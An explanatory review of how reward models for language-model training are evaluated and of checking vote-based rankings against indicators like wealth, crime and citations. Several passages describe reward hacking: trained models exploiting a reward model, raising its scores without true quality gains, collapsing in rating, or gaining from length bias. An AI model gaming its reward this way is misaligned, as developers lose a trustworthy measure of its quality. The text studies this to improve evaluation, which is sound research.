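Testing reward models on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation between their accuracy and the results from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. A different measure of agreement raised the correlations to 0.677 and 0.688. Calibration barely predicted the results, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

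With the total number of answers fixed, five answers per prompt usually worked better than two answers each for more prompts. That comparison favors larger groups because five answers to one prompt form ten pairs, while five answers split into twos form only two or three. When the researchers instead fixed the number of simulated human comparisons, larger groups still helped for best-of-N, though the benefit soon faded on a small budget. Larger groups had no significant advantage for PPO.

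### Why the gaps between scores matter

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so distorted gaps between them do no harm, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning can be extremely slow when the gaps are small, no matter how accurate the order is.

They measure the gaps by the reward variance. Let *π*(*y*) be the probability that the language model gives answer *y* to a prompt *x*, let *r*(*y*) be the answer's score, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average score of its answers to that prompt. Then

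$$\text{Var}(x) = \sum_{y} \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)^2$$

The variance of the reward is half the average squared difference between the scores of two random answers from the language model. Answers that the model almost never gives barely affect it.

In the example below, both reward models correctly rank the answers A, B, C, D, and both use the full scale from −1 to 1.

| Answer | Probability | First model's score | Second model's score |
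|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| C | 1/3 | −0.20 | 0.88 |
| D | almost 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Reward variance | | 0.24 | 0.0024 |

In the simplest kind of language model, where every answer has its own adjustable number, each training step changes that number in proportion to *π*(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − $\bar{r}$). For answer A, this is 0.2 with the first reward model and 0.02 with the second, so learning starts ten times more slowly with the second.

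The theorem covers language models in general. Let *t* be the training time needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount. Then

$$t \;\ge\; c \cdot \big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where *c* depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the length of the answers and the network. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own scores. In the example, the variance is 100 times smaller for the second model, so the minimum time is about 4.6 times longer.

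Multiplying all the second model's scores by a constant would help, but the researchers rule out this gain by putting all reward models on a common scale. Rescaling the scores separately for each prompt, as the algorithm GRPO usually does, would make the two models in the example equivalent. With real scores, it would also magnify meaningless differences between equally good answers.

Reward variance also depends on the language model. If a different language model mostly gave answers C and D, the second reward model would separate its answers better than the first would. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be better than another for training one language model but worse for training a different one, so no single ranking of reward models holds for every language model.

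### Testing the theory

Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, and treated a well-regarded reward model's scores as the true ones. They trained five other reward models on answers from Pythia and an existing dataset, mixed in different proportions. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. The last column compares the six by how much they improved the language model's true score after one pass through the training prompts, inferred from the published rank correlations.

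| Share of training pairs from Pythia | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| True order, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The perfectly accurate reward model came fifth. For the first couple of passes, one of the trained reward models worked better than even the uncompressed true scores, which had a variance of 0.256. This advantage is temporary because, with longer training, true quality levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may start to fall.

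Over all six models, reward variance had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with true improvement, compared with 0.20 for accuracy on Pythia's answers and −0.54 for accuracy on the dataset's answers. But variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers rank the five trained models in the same order, and both have a correlation of 0.6 with improvement among those five. The gap between these two measures therefore comes entirely from the sixth model, which is artificial. The experiment confirms that compressed scores slow learning, but it is weaker evidence that variance is the better guide when choosing between ordinary reward models.

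A second experiment used four public reward models and several language models. The reward model that gave the best results differed between language models, as the theory predicts. One reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every language model. A large variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward model is accurate, and RM-Gemma-2B produced the largest rise in its own scores. Because it was inaccurate, the true quality did not rise to match.

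*MMR1* (2025) proves a matching result in the other direction, that the expected improvement from training on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Improvement here means a rise in the score used for training, which may not be accurate. Developers have started to choose training prompts by their reward variance, and *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) extends this approach to tasks without a checkable answer.

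The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight language model, describes two failures in using a reward model. When the reward model scored answers one at a time, the scores for each prompt filled only about a quarter of the available range. When the developers instead used the reward model's confidence in its comparisons as the reward, answers received almost the maximum reward for tiny or nonexistent differences in quality. Using only its verdict on which of two answers was better worked best.

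### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that some errors barely affect training and others can even speed it up. An error on an answer the language model almost never gives has little influence, at least for a limited training time. Scoring a bad answer too low is also usually harmless, since training moves the model away from that answer anyway.

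The helpful errors are those that score mediocre answers too low. Suppose a language model gives a bad answer 70% of the time, a mediocre one 29% and an excellent one 1%, with true scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average score is 0.155. By the rule above, the first training step pushes the mediocre answer up by 0.29 × 0.345 = 0.100 and the excellent one by 0.01 × 0.845 = 0.008. Training therefore moves toward the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0 is less accurate, but training with it pushes up only the excellent answer. Progress is slower at first, but the language model may reach the excellent answer sooner.

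Shang and colleagues used this idea to design versions of accuracy that give less weight to harmless errors. In tests with three families of language models, the new measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Votes on the trained language models

The studies so far used a reward model as the ground truth. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine leading reward models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between the nine trained models and three untrained ones.

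The training method was DPO, which is simpler than PPO. The language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model picked the best answer and a lower-ranked one. The language model then learned to prefer the best answer to the other. The pairs stayed fixed during training, so no reward model scored the answers the language model produced as it trained.

The best of the nine copies scored 1,216 on the Arena scale, compared with 1,178 for the untrained original. Four copies scored slightly below the original, though the margins of error overlap. The best copy would beat the worst in about 56% of votes.

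The researchers then checked which less resource-intensive tests would have predicted these results. In one group of tests, which used 16,038 earlier Arena votes on answers from 20 chatbots, pairwise accuracy was the best predictor. The match between a reward model's ranking of the chatbots and the human ranking had almost no predictive value. Athene-RM-8B, for example, agreed with only 65% of single votes, but its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the human one because many of its errors canceled out. These errors don't cancel out in training, which uses the reward model's judgments of single answers.

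The other group of tests used 2,555 questions in mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and following instructions. Each had 32 answers from one language model, and a program could check which were correct. The researchers dropped most questions on which almost all or almost none of the answers were correct. They measured how often a reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, and how often the answer it scored highest, out of 1 to 32, was correct. On the programming questions, many reward models picked a correct answer less often as the number of answers grew, which is over-optimization measured against answers whose correctness had been checked.

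How often a reward model preferred correct answers also predicted the votes on the language model trained with it, especially in mathematics, but less well than its accuracy on human votes did. People don't vote on correctness alone. InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the correct program only 44% of the time, yet the copy of the language model trained with it came third of nine. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for the style of the answers, accuracy on human votes predicted the scores slightly less well, while the tests of correctness predicted them as well as before.

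A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt was the best predictor of the trained language model's quality, better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80. The researchers suggest this is because training can exploit any weak area. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for this correlation is about 0.3 to 0.96. The true correlation is probably lower than 0.80, because that figure is the best result from many combinations of measure and category.

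### Strong prediction for best-of-N, weak for training

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison. Their benchmark, which Thies and colleagues used to measure calibration, has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. They tested 113 reward models on it and then used each to pick the best of 16 answers in seven other tests, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Across the models, the average score on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the average score on the seven tests.

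Theory gives some reason to expect this. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N achieves the best possible win rate if the reward model accurately orders pairs of the language model's own answers and *N* is well chosen. If *N* is too large, best-of-N can still select worthless answers with high scores, as in the example of the top-scoring phrase. They propose a variant that avoids this by penalizing unlikely answers.

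Malik and colleagues also used PPO to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, separately with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very low reward model scores on the benchmark predicted poor results. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the language model to about the same average, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

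Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than that because they came from a different line of models. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model, but reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct trained Tulu noticeably less well than those built from Tulu. Changing the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not remove the difference. Reward models trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO also did worse. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

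They don't establish why the family matters. A reward model from another family may separate the language model's answers less well, which would fit Razin and colleagues' theory, or it may misjudge those answers more often.

### Personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can choose the answer that suits a particular user. A language model wrote two answers to each question, one that met the user's known needs and one that avoided them. People rated both kinds of answer as good in general. The best of the 17 ready-made reward models picked the one that met the user's needs in about 75% of pairs.

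The researchers then used six of the reward models with a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and had a larger model grade the results. The Spearman correlation between accuracy on their benchmark and those results was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, although they describe accuracy as a faithful predictor. The correlations for two older personalized benchmarks were even lower, between 0.03 and 0.14.

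With six reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. These two correlations depend heavily on one model, InternLM2-1.8B, which was the least accurate of the six but came second in both uses. Without it, they would be 0.70 and 0.90. The margins of error that Ma and colleagues report for each reward model's accuracy are narrow because each subject area has about a thousand test pairs, but they don't measure how the results would differ with another six reward models.

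The PPO results also show how little accuracy reveals about over-optimization. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had similar accuracy in all three subject areas.

| Subject | Accuracy | Grade before PPO | Grade after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 67% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Lifestyle and personal development | 67% | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Society and culture | 72% | 0.14 | 0.02 |

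PPO lowered seven of the 18 grades across the six reward models and three subjects. Best-of-16 raised every grade. The researchers had set PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, which makes such drops more likely.

*RMGAP* also tests whether reward models can adapt to different preferences. It uses four answers in different styles, each with a separate prompt that it suits. The best reward models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly but found the best of the four answers only 49% of the time. Two of them had almost identical accuracy on both measures, but when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, one kept the same order of answers in 58% of cases and the other in only 16%. An unstable order would add noise to training, but the researchers did not train a language model, so the effect on results is unknown.

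### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation of accuracy with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | RLOO, a relative of PPO | 0.20 or −0.54, depending on the test answers |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Up to 0.80 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-N | 0.87 |
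| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-N | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | 0.37 |

(The figures for Frick and colleagues and for Malik and colleagues are Pearson correlations, and the others are Spearman correlations.)

Part of the disagreement comes from how each training method uses the reward model's scores. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, each reward model only picked winners and losers for DPO, so the gaps between its scores had no effect. Their finding that accuracy is the best predictor therefore doesn't contradict the theory about reward variance and may not carry over to PPO.

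The correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ in quality. Malik and colleagues included very weak ones, which are easy to tell from strong ones. If their 113 reward models had varied only a quarter as much in benchmark score, with everything else the same, the correlation would have been about 0.40 instead of 0.87. Frick and colleagues chose their nine from the top of the original RewardBench, and among these, higher RewardBench scores went with slightly worse trained language models. A narrow range makes such a reversal more likely. Another possible cause is that some developers tuned their reward models to the benchmark.

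The studies also differ on whose answers to test reward models on. Wen and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from testing on answers by the language model they were going to improve. Their reward models differed only in label noise, so a model that was better on one source of answers was probably better on the others. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models on different sources, and accuracy on one source poorly predicted accuracy on another. Reward models from different developers are more like Razin's, which is a good reason to test them on the language model's own answers.

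Finally, the results depend on when training stops. Razin and colleagues' correlations are from an early stage, when fast learning counts most. Malik and colleagues reported the best point in each PPO run, which hides slow progress and any later collapse. The developers of Beam followed whole runs by regularly comparing the language model's answers with those of other models. With the first version of their method, the language model's rating peaked early and then collapsed as it learned to exploit the reward model. The rating leveled off early with the second version and kept improving throughout only with the final one. The developers also subtracted points for long answers, because the reward model favored them.

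## Which outside indicators have been compared with such rankings?

Developers can test a reward model by training a language model with it and asking people whether the answers improved. A map of deprivation or a ranking of research papers can't be tested this way, so researchers usually compare it with an outside indicator, such as household wealth or citations. Studies can use an indicator at different stages, so these comparisons are less similar than they look.

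### Three uses of an indicator

If residents have compared a city's districts in pairs, a researcher who knows each district's average income can rank the districts from the votes alone and check how closely the ranking follows income. This is a check because income played no part in the ranking. The researcher can instead train a model on pairs in which the richer district counts as the winner. Income then replaces the votes as the training label, and the model's accuracy shows how well it predicts income. The researcher can also use income to choose which pairs to test, for example by keeping only those in which one district is at least twice as rich as the other.

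Selecting pairs this way raises accuracy because it removes the close ones. Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the indicator, and both follow bell curves. The model then orders 67% of random pairs as the indicator does. If every test pair instead matches an item from the top tenth of the indicator with one from the bottom tenth, the same model gets 92% right.

Schools can compare rankings of student essays with teachers' marks, since teachers already mark most essays. The marks should come from teachers who did not vote, or the comparison will partly measure how consistent the same people are. Even with separate teachers, the ranking and the marks could agree because both groups reward long essays and neat handwriting.

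Many studies combine these uses. For example, Xin and colleagues used conference review scores both to choose pairs of research ideas and to label them.

### Residents' votes on Dar es Salaam

Dar es Salaam, the largest city in Tanzania, grows so fast that official statistics soon go out of date. Seymour, Sirl and colleagues (2020), in *The Bayesian Spatial Bradley-Terry Model*, therefore asked residents which areas were better off. Over two weeks in August 2018, 224 people made 75,078 comparisons among the city's 452 subwards, its smallest administrative areas. The participants were mostly students, taxi drivers and other people who knew the city widely. Each marked the parts of the city they knew, then repeatedly chose the more affluent of two subwards from those parts, shown with names and zoomable images.

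The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model that expects neighboring subwards to have similar scores, which helps most when votes are scarce. With only the 13,361 comparisons from the first two days, its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with those from the full data, and their average error was about half that of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With all the votes, the two models gave very similar results. Ties made up 14.6% of the comparisons. The researchers picked a winner at random for each tie, and the ranking barely changed when they instead discarded ties or counted them as half a win for each side.

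Seymour and colleagues did not compare the ranking with an outside indicator, and they knew of no other estimates for such small areas. In *Urban mapping in Dar es Salaam using AJIVE*, Carrington, Dryden and colleagues (2024) later used the scores from the votes as the standard for testing whether phone records and satellite images could reveal deprivation.

The phone records came from 593 towers over 122 days in 2014, and gave 20 measures such as the number of calls and how far away people's contacts were. A neural network trained on ordinary photographs turned the satellite images into 1,536 further measures. Carrington and colleagues used AJIVE, a method that separates the variation two datasets share from the variation found in only one. It produced two shared components and one specific to each dataset, without using the votes. Across the 383 subwards with usable images, the second shared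 component had a correlation of 0.67 with the vote scores, while the other three components had little or no correlation with them.

Correlation is symmetric, so this is also a check on the votes. Three quite different sources share some information, but it may not be about deprivation. One end of the component consists of commercial and industrial areas near the center and the coast, and the other of rural or semi-rural areas, so phone use, buildings and residents' votes could all reflect how urban an area is. Names are another concern, since a subward's reputation could influence votes long after the place has changed.

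Carrington and colleagues also had a 2019 survey in which about eight people per subward answered questions about it, including whether poverty was a problem and whether people there were well paid. Surprisingly, these answers were by far the worst predictor of the vote scores, and the phone records were the best. Eight answers per subward are a noisy measure, and the researchers suggest that their methods may not suit survey answers on short scales. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the votes, because the survey asked about poverty directly, whereas the voters may have relied on what they knew of an area's buildings, businesses and reputation.

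### A language model's votes on satellite images

In *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level*, Sarmadi, Hall and colleagues (2025) used a household wealth index as a straightforward check, but a language model, GPT-4o, cast all the votes. It saw satellite images of two places at a time and had to name the wealthier one. The index covered 608 places in Tanzania and came from a national survey in 2015 and 2016. It combines household possessions, such as bicycles and televisions, with water supply and sanitation.

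The researchers ran all 184,528 possible pairs and got a usable answer for 157,771. The ranking from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the survey's wealth index (95% interval 0.50 to 0.61).

GPT-4o's answers were very consistent. Cycles of three places (A over B, B over C, but C over A) were about 2% as common as they would be if the answers were random, and the final ranking agreed with 95% of the answers. But a rho of 0.56 means only about 70% of pairs are in the same order as in the survey, if both measures follow bell curves. Collecting more answers from GPT-4o would have done little to bring the ranking closer to the survey.

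For comparison, two other models were trained on the wealth index itself instead of votes. The first, a neural network, made predictions that had a rho of 0.78 with the index. The second used only features that experts had identified in the images, and its rho was 0.59, not significantly different from GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was better than the second model at identifying the poorest fifth of places and worse at identifying the richest fifth, which matters if the purpose is to direct aid.

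GPT-4o may have done little more than separate towns from villages. Sarmadi and colleagues note that the images it ranked as wealthy usually show town-like layouts and green vegetation, while those it ranked as poor are dry and sparsely populated. Towns are richer on average, so separating them from villages would be enough to produce a fair correlation. Calculating rho separately for towns and villages would show how much of the correlation remains within each group.

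GPT-4o gave unreliable answers when asked only which image was wealthier, so the researchers told it to look at building materials, the number of floors, greenery, paved roads and power lines. The correlation therefore reflects how well those features indicate wealth in Tanzania as well as what GPT-4o learned about poverty.

Other problems would make the ranking look worse than it is. The survey's organizers shift the published coordinates to protect people's privacy, so some images may show the wrong place. Some places may also have changed between the survey and the date of the image.

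### Perceived safety, crime and activity

Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo created Place Pulse 1.0, which used 4,109 street images from New York, Boston, Linz and Salzburg. They compared the votes with crime in *The Collaborative Image of the City* (2013). According to *Are Safer Looking Neighborhoods More Lively?* (De Nadai, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2016), Salesses and colleagues found that violent crime was related to how much perceived safety varies within an area.

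That finding links crime to variation in the scores, meaning the contrast between streets that look safe and streets that don't. This is an unusual check on the votes, because to test whether they identify dangerous streets, one would first look for more crime in areas with a low average score. Contrasts between streets may be most common where rich and poor people live close together, in which case inequality could explain both the contrast and the crime.

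De Nadai and colleagues compared perceived safety with activity in Rome and Milan. The comparison draws on the writer Jane Jacobs, who argued in 1961 that people on the street and at their windows keep a neighborhood safe. If people avoid places that look unsafe, those places lose this protection.

This study provides only indirect evidence about the votes, because it compares activity with a neural network's scores. The researchers trained the network on scores from the earlier Place Pulse votes, used it to score 158,018 new street images of Milan and Rome, and averaged the scores by district. Where they could compare these averages with scores from votes on Italian images, the correlation was 0.49 in Milan and 0.55 in Rome. Some of the gap isn't due to the network's errors, because streets had changed since the voters' images were taken and few people had voted on each image.

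The researchers measured activity by counting people using their phones in each district between February and June 2015, with data from an operator that has about a third of the Italian market. They estimated how activity related to perceived safety among districts with similar population density, employment, deprivation and distance from the center. The coefficient for perceived safety was 0.105, compared with 0.328 for the density of employees. Safer-looking districts also had a larger share of women and of people over 50, and a smaller share of people under 30.

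De Nadai and colleagues don't claim that a safe appearance causes activity. The cause could run the other way, since busy districts attract shops and investment, which make streets look better. The phone data also include people at home. Activity is not a measure of safety, so even a much stronger link would not show that the network had ranked the streets correctly. For example, the negative result for people under 30 is hardly a sign that the safety scores are wrong, because young people may go to nightlife districts.

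### Citations in place of votes

Citation counts can be used to compare two papers without organizing a vote. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to build a training set of 720,341 pairs from papers published up to 2024. The more-cited paper in each pair counts as the winner. Both papers come from the same subfield and about the same time, because older papers and papers in large fields collect more citations.

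Citations also determined which pairs to use. The two papers in a training pair had to differ by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. For the main test, they had to differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count. The results therefore don't cover papers with similar numbers of citations.

The researchers trained several language models to read two titles and abstracts, reason about them and name the more-cited paper. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. Each test pair appeared in both orders, and an answer counted only if it was right both times. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25%, and a model that always names the first paper scores 0%. The rule also makes some gains look very large. The smallest model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but much of that must come from learning to give the same answer in both orders.

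The best trained model, with 30 billion parameters, gives a clearer picture, because it was fairly consistent to begin with.

| What decides the winner | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers published up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
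| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 81.6% on the main test without special training. Its score differed from the trained model's by 1.1 points, which is well within the margin of error, although the trained model did better in physics and mathematics and worse in computer science.

The last two rows come closest to a check, because the model learned only from citations. The peer-review scores are from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The model predicts these scores better than it predicts citations because of how the pairs were chosen. Tong and colleagues removed papers whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed, then matched papers from the top tenth of review scores with papers from the bottom tenth. The typical gap was about six points on a ten-point scale. By the bell-curve calculation above, 88.5% on such pairs corresponds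 to roughly 65% on random pairs of submissions. The pairs for online attention also had to differ by at least 96 points on a score that counts mentions in news, social media and similar sources.

To test transfer between fields, the researchers trained another copy of the model on computer science alone. Its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics, from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 63.9% to 71.2% in a group of other fields. These gains are roughly a third to a half of those from training on all fields, with about a tenth of the training pairs. Some of what attracts citations is evidently common to many fields. The result for biology is weaker. The model trained on all the other fields reached only 70.6% there (with a margin of error of about seven points), even though the citation gaps were very wide, with a median of 134.

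A language model might score well only because it has memorized which papers became famous. Tong and colleagues tested this with 194 pairs of papers published between September and December 2025, after the release of the model they started from. Training still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%, which memorization can't explain. Well-known authors could also explain high scores, so they tested 541 pairs of papers by the same computer scientist, in the same subfield and quarter of the year. They also tested 245 pairs on very similar topics, as measured by a language model's representation of the text. In these two tests, training raised the accuracy of the two main models by 8 to 12 points.

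These controls are good, but fashion remains a plausible explanation. Two papers can be on similar topics while only one concerns a method that is about to become popular. In one example of its reasoning, the model favored a paper on an optimization algorithm over one on generating training data, on the grounds that such algorithms stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it judges the subject more than the quality of the research. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. The papers from 2025 had at most about 18 months to collect theirs.

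The researchers then used a smaller version of the model as a reward model. A second language model proposed eight research ideas at a time, the reward model compared every pair, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. After this training, a panel of three other language models preferred the new ideas to the untrained version's ideas 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the reward model had not learned from citations. No outside indicator supports this result, because nobody has published or cited the ideas, and the panel, like the reward model, judged which idea would receive more citations.

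### Awards, patents and downloads

If citations, awards and patents all measured the same underlying quality, a model should predict each of them about equally well. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a test, with a benchmark of about 216,000 pairs from 19 fields. It uses seven indicators, and the pairs for each are both selected and labelled using that indicator. For six of them, the winner must have at least twice the loser's count. For awards, one paper has a prize and the other doesn't. The table shows accuracy for a small language model, Qwen3-4B, before and after training on all seven indicators, and for OpenAI's larger o4-mini, which had no special training.

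| Indicator | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Qwen3-4B, trained | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards | 68.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| News and social media | 58.7% | 72.0% | 62.7% |
| Citations | 63.0% | 69.9% | 68.8% |
| Downloads of AI models | 54.1% | 64.4% | 55.7% |
| Patents that refer to the paper | 54.9% | 64.0% | 60.4% |
| Downloads of datasets | 56.0% | 63.0% | 58.9% |
| Stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 57.3% | 62.6% | 65.8% |

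Most of these figures are modest, given that guessing scores 50% and every pair has a clear winner. The citation result is also well below the 77.3% that Tong and colleagues obtained with a model of the same size, despite their stricter scoring rule. Their pairs were easier, because the papers had to be at least 32 citations apart, while *SCIIMPACT* could pair papers with 20 and 10 citations. Tong and colleagues also had far more citation pairs for training.

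Awards stand out, mainly because of the Nobel Prize results. Each Nobel pair matches a prize-winning paper with another paper by the same scientist. Trained models averaged 89.8% on these pairs and 74.8% on pairs based on best-paper awards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Nobel-winning work may contain clearer signs of a discovery, and that text about it is common in language models' training data. The second explanation seems stronger, since untrained models already averaged 73.7% on the Nobel pairs and 60.6% on the best-paper pairs.

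Repeated papers may add to the problem. The limits that Zhu and colleagues set for each field imply that at least 17,000 of the pairs involve Nobel Prizes. Fewer than 700 people have ever won one in physics, chemistry or medicine, so the same winning papers must appear repeatedly. If the researchers divided pairs rather than papers between training and testing, many of the test papers had already appeared in the training data, labeled as winners.

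Zhu and colleagues argue that memory cannot be the main factor, because training would then have helped very little. But training can also teach a model to use what it remembers. Their results by date are better evidence. Models predicted citations about equally well for papers from 2001 to 2005 and from 2016 to 2020, even though they would be expected to remember more about the older papers' reputations.

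Zhu and colleagues also trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on one indicator each. These averaged 63.2% on their own indicators, compared with 68.5% for the copy trained on all seven. The researchers conclude that the indicators complement one another, but the combined copy also had several times as much training data, which could also explain its higher score. Training a copy on an equally large set of pairs from one indicator would distinguish between the two explanations.

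### Reviews by AI systems

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines AI systems that read a research paper and list its problems. If the systems work, weaker papers should get more comments, so the number of comments can serve as a score. The study used outside indicators to choose and label the test papers, but not to train anything. The score doesn't use votes, but the test is the same as for a ranking learned from votes.

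The researchers used four proxies for quality, and for each they selected 30 strong and 30 weak papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences in 2021 and 2022. They ran the most expensive models on a subset of 74 papers. The best combination on that subset was GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, an open-source system from a lab at the University of Chicago, where most of the researchers work. It averaged 22 comments on weak papers and 16 on strong ones. The weak paper received more comments in 83% of pairs of one weak and one strong paper, counting ties as half.

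| Proxy | Strong papers | Weak papers | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Most citations per year | Rejected and never published | 87% (69–99%) |
| Conference | Accepted and singled out for an award or a talk | Rejected | 66% (40–89%) |
| Reviewers | Highest review scores | Lowest review scores | 94% (80–100%) |
| Composite | Award winners with the most citations and highest scores | Never published, with the lowest scores | 84% (64–98%) |

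The reviewer proxy uses the two extremes of a scale, while the conference proxy draws at random from highlighted and rejected papers. This could explain much of the gap between 94% and 66%. The interval for the conference proxy also includes 50%, so the system may be no better than guessing at telling highlighted papers from rejected ones. The system's lead over the others is also uncertain. A plain prompt to a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 80% with fewer than four comments per paper.

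A paper can also receive more comments for reasons unrelated to the research. Accepted papers are usually corrected before publication, so if Nguyen and colleagues used final versions, the strong papers had already had errors fixed. Weak papers may also be less carefully written, which gives a system more small faults to list. Nguyen and colleagues partly address this by also counting major and moderate problems separately. They left out minor problems because their number correlated poorly with quality. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 78% for major problems and 91% for moderate ones, so minor complaints about wording do not explain the result.

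## What does agreement with an outside indicator prove?

Suppose a ranking of research papers, learned from experts' votes, has a correlation of 0.5 with citation counts. This is good evidence for the ranking only if three things are true:

- Citations track the quality that the experts were asked to judge.
- The errors in the citation counts are independent of the errors in the votes.
- The papers in the comparison are like the papers that people will use the ranking for.

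A calculation shows how much depends on independent errors. Let $r_1$ be the ranking's correlation with the indicator, here 0.5, and suppose we somehow knew that the indicator's correlation with true quality, $r_2$, was 0.7. If the errors are independent, $r_1$ is the product of $r_2$ and the ranking's own correlation with quality, which must then be 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. If the errors may be related, all we know is that the ranking's correlation with quality lies within

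$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}$$

which runs from −0.27 to 0.97. The ranking could be almost perfect or slightly worse than useless. The whole range is above zero only if the squares of $r_1$ and $r_2$ add up to more than 1. GPT-4o's ranking of places in Tanzania had a correlation of 0.56 with household wealth, so the wealth index would need a correlation of about 0.83 with real poverty to meet this condition.

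### Indicators that measure something else

Place Pulse asked voters which of two streets looks safer, while crime statistics measure how much crime is recorded there. *Revisiting Broken Windows Theory* (2025) cites surveys in which Americans overestimate the crime rate, and treats the effect of things like abandoned buildings on perceived danger separately from their effect on crime. A tidy street with many burglaries lowers the correlation between votes and crime even if every voter answered the question correctly. A city should check the votes against crime if it wants to find dangerous streets, but if it wants to know where people feel unsafe, it should ask other people how safe they feel on the same streets.

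Citations also depend on things other than quality. Larivière and Gingras (2009), in *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, compared identical papers published in two journals. The copy in the journal with the higher impact factor received twice as many citations on average. *Citation proximus* found that, in US economics, close ties between collaborators predicted citations better than any other factor it examined, and that prestige mattered mainly for highly cited papers.

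*A normative theory of luck* argues that early luck can compound until the most-cited papers have lower expected merit than some papers with fewer citations. Citations would then be least useful for picking the very best papers. The paper's only evidence is an exploratory survey of academics, so this effect is possible but not established.

### Fame can raise both votes and citations

Errors in citations do less damage if the voters don't share them, but an author's fame can affect both citations and votes. Huber and colleagues tested the effect of fame on reviewers in 2022 with an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his little-known former student. *Pandora's Box* describes how the reviewers in the main comparison had all accepted an invitation that named no author. Each then received a randomly assigned version that named Smith, Inoua or nobody. According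 to *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), 22.6% recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, 48.2% when they saw no name and 65.4% when they saw Inoua's.

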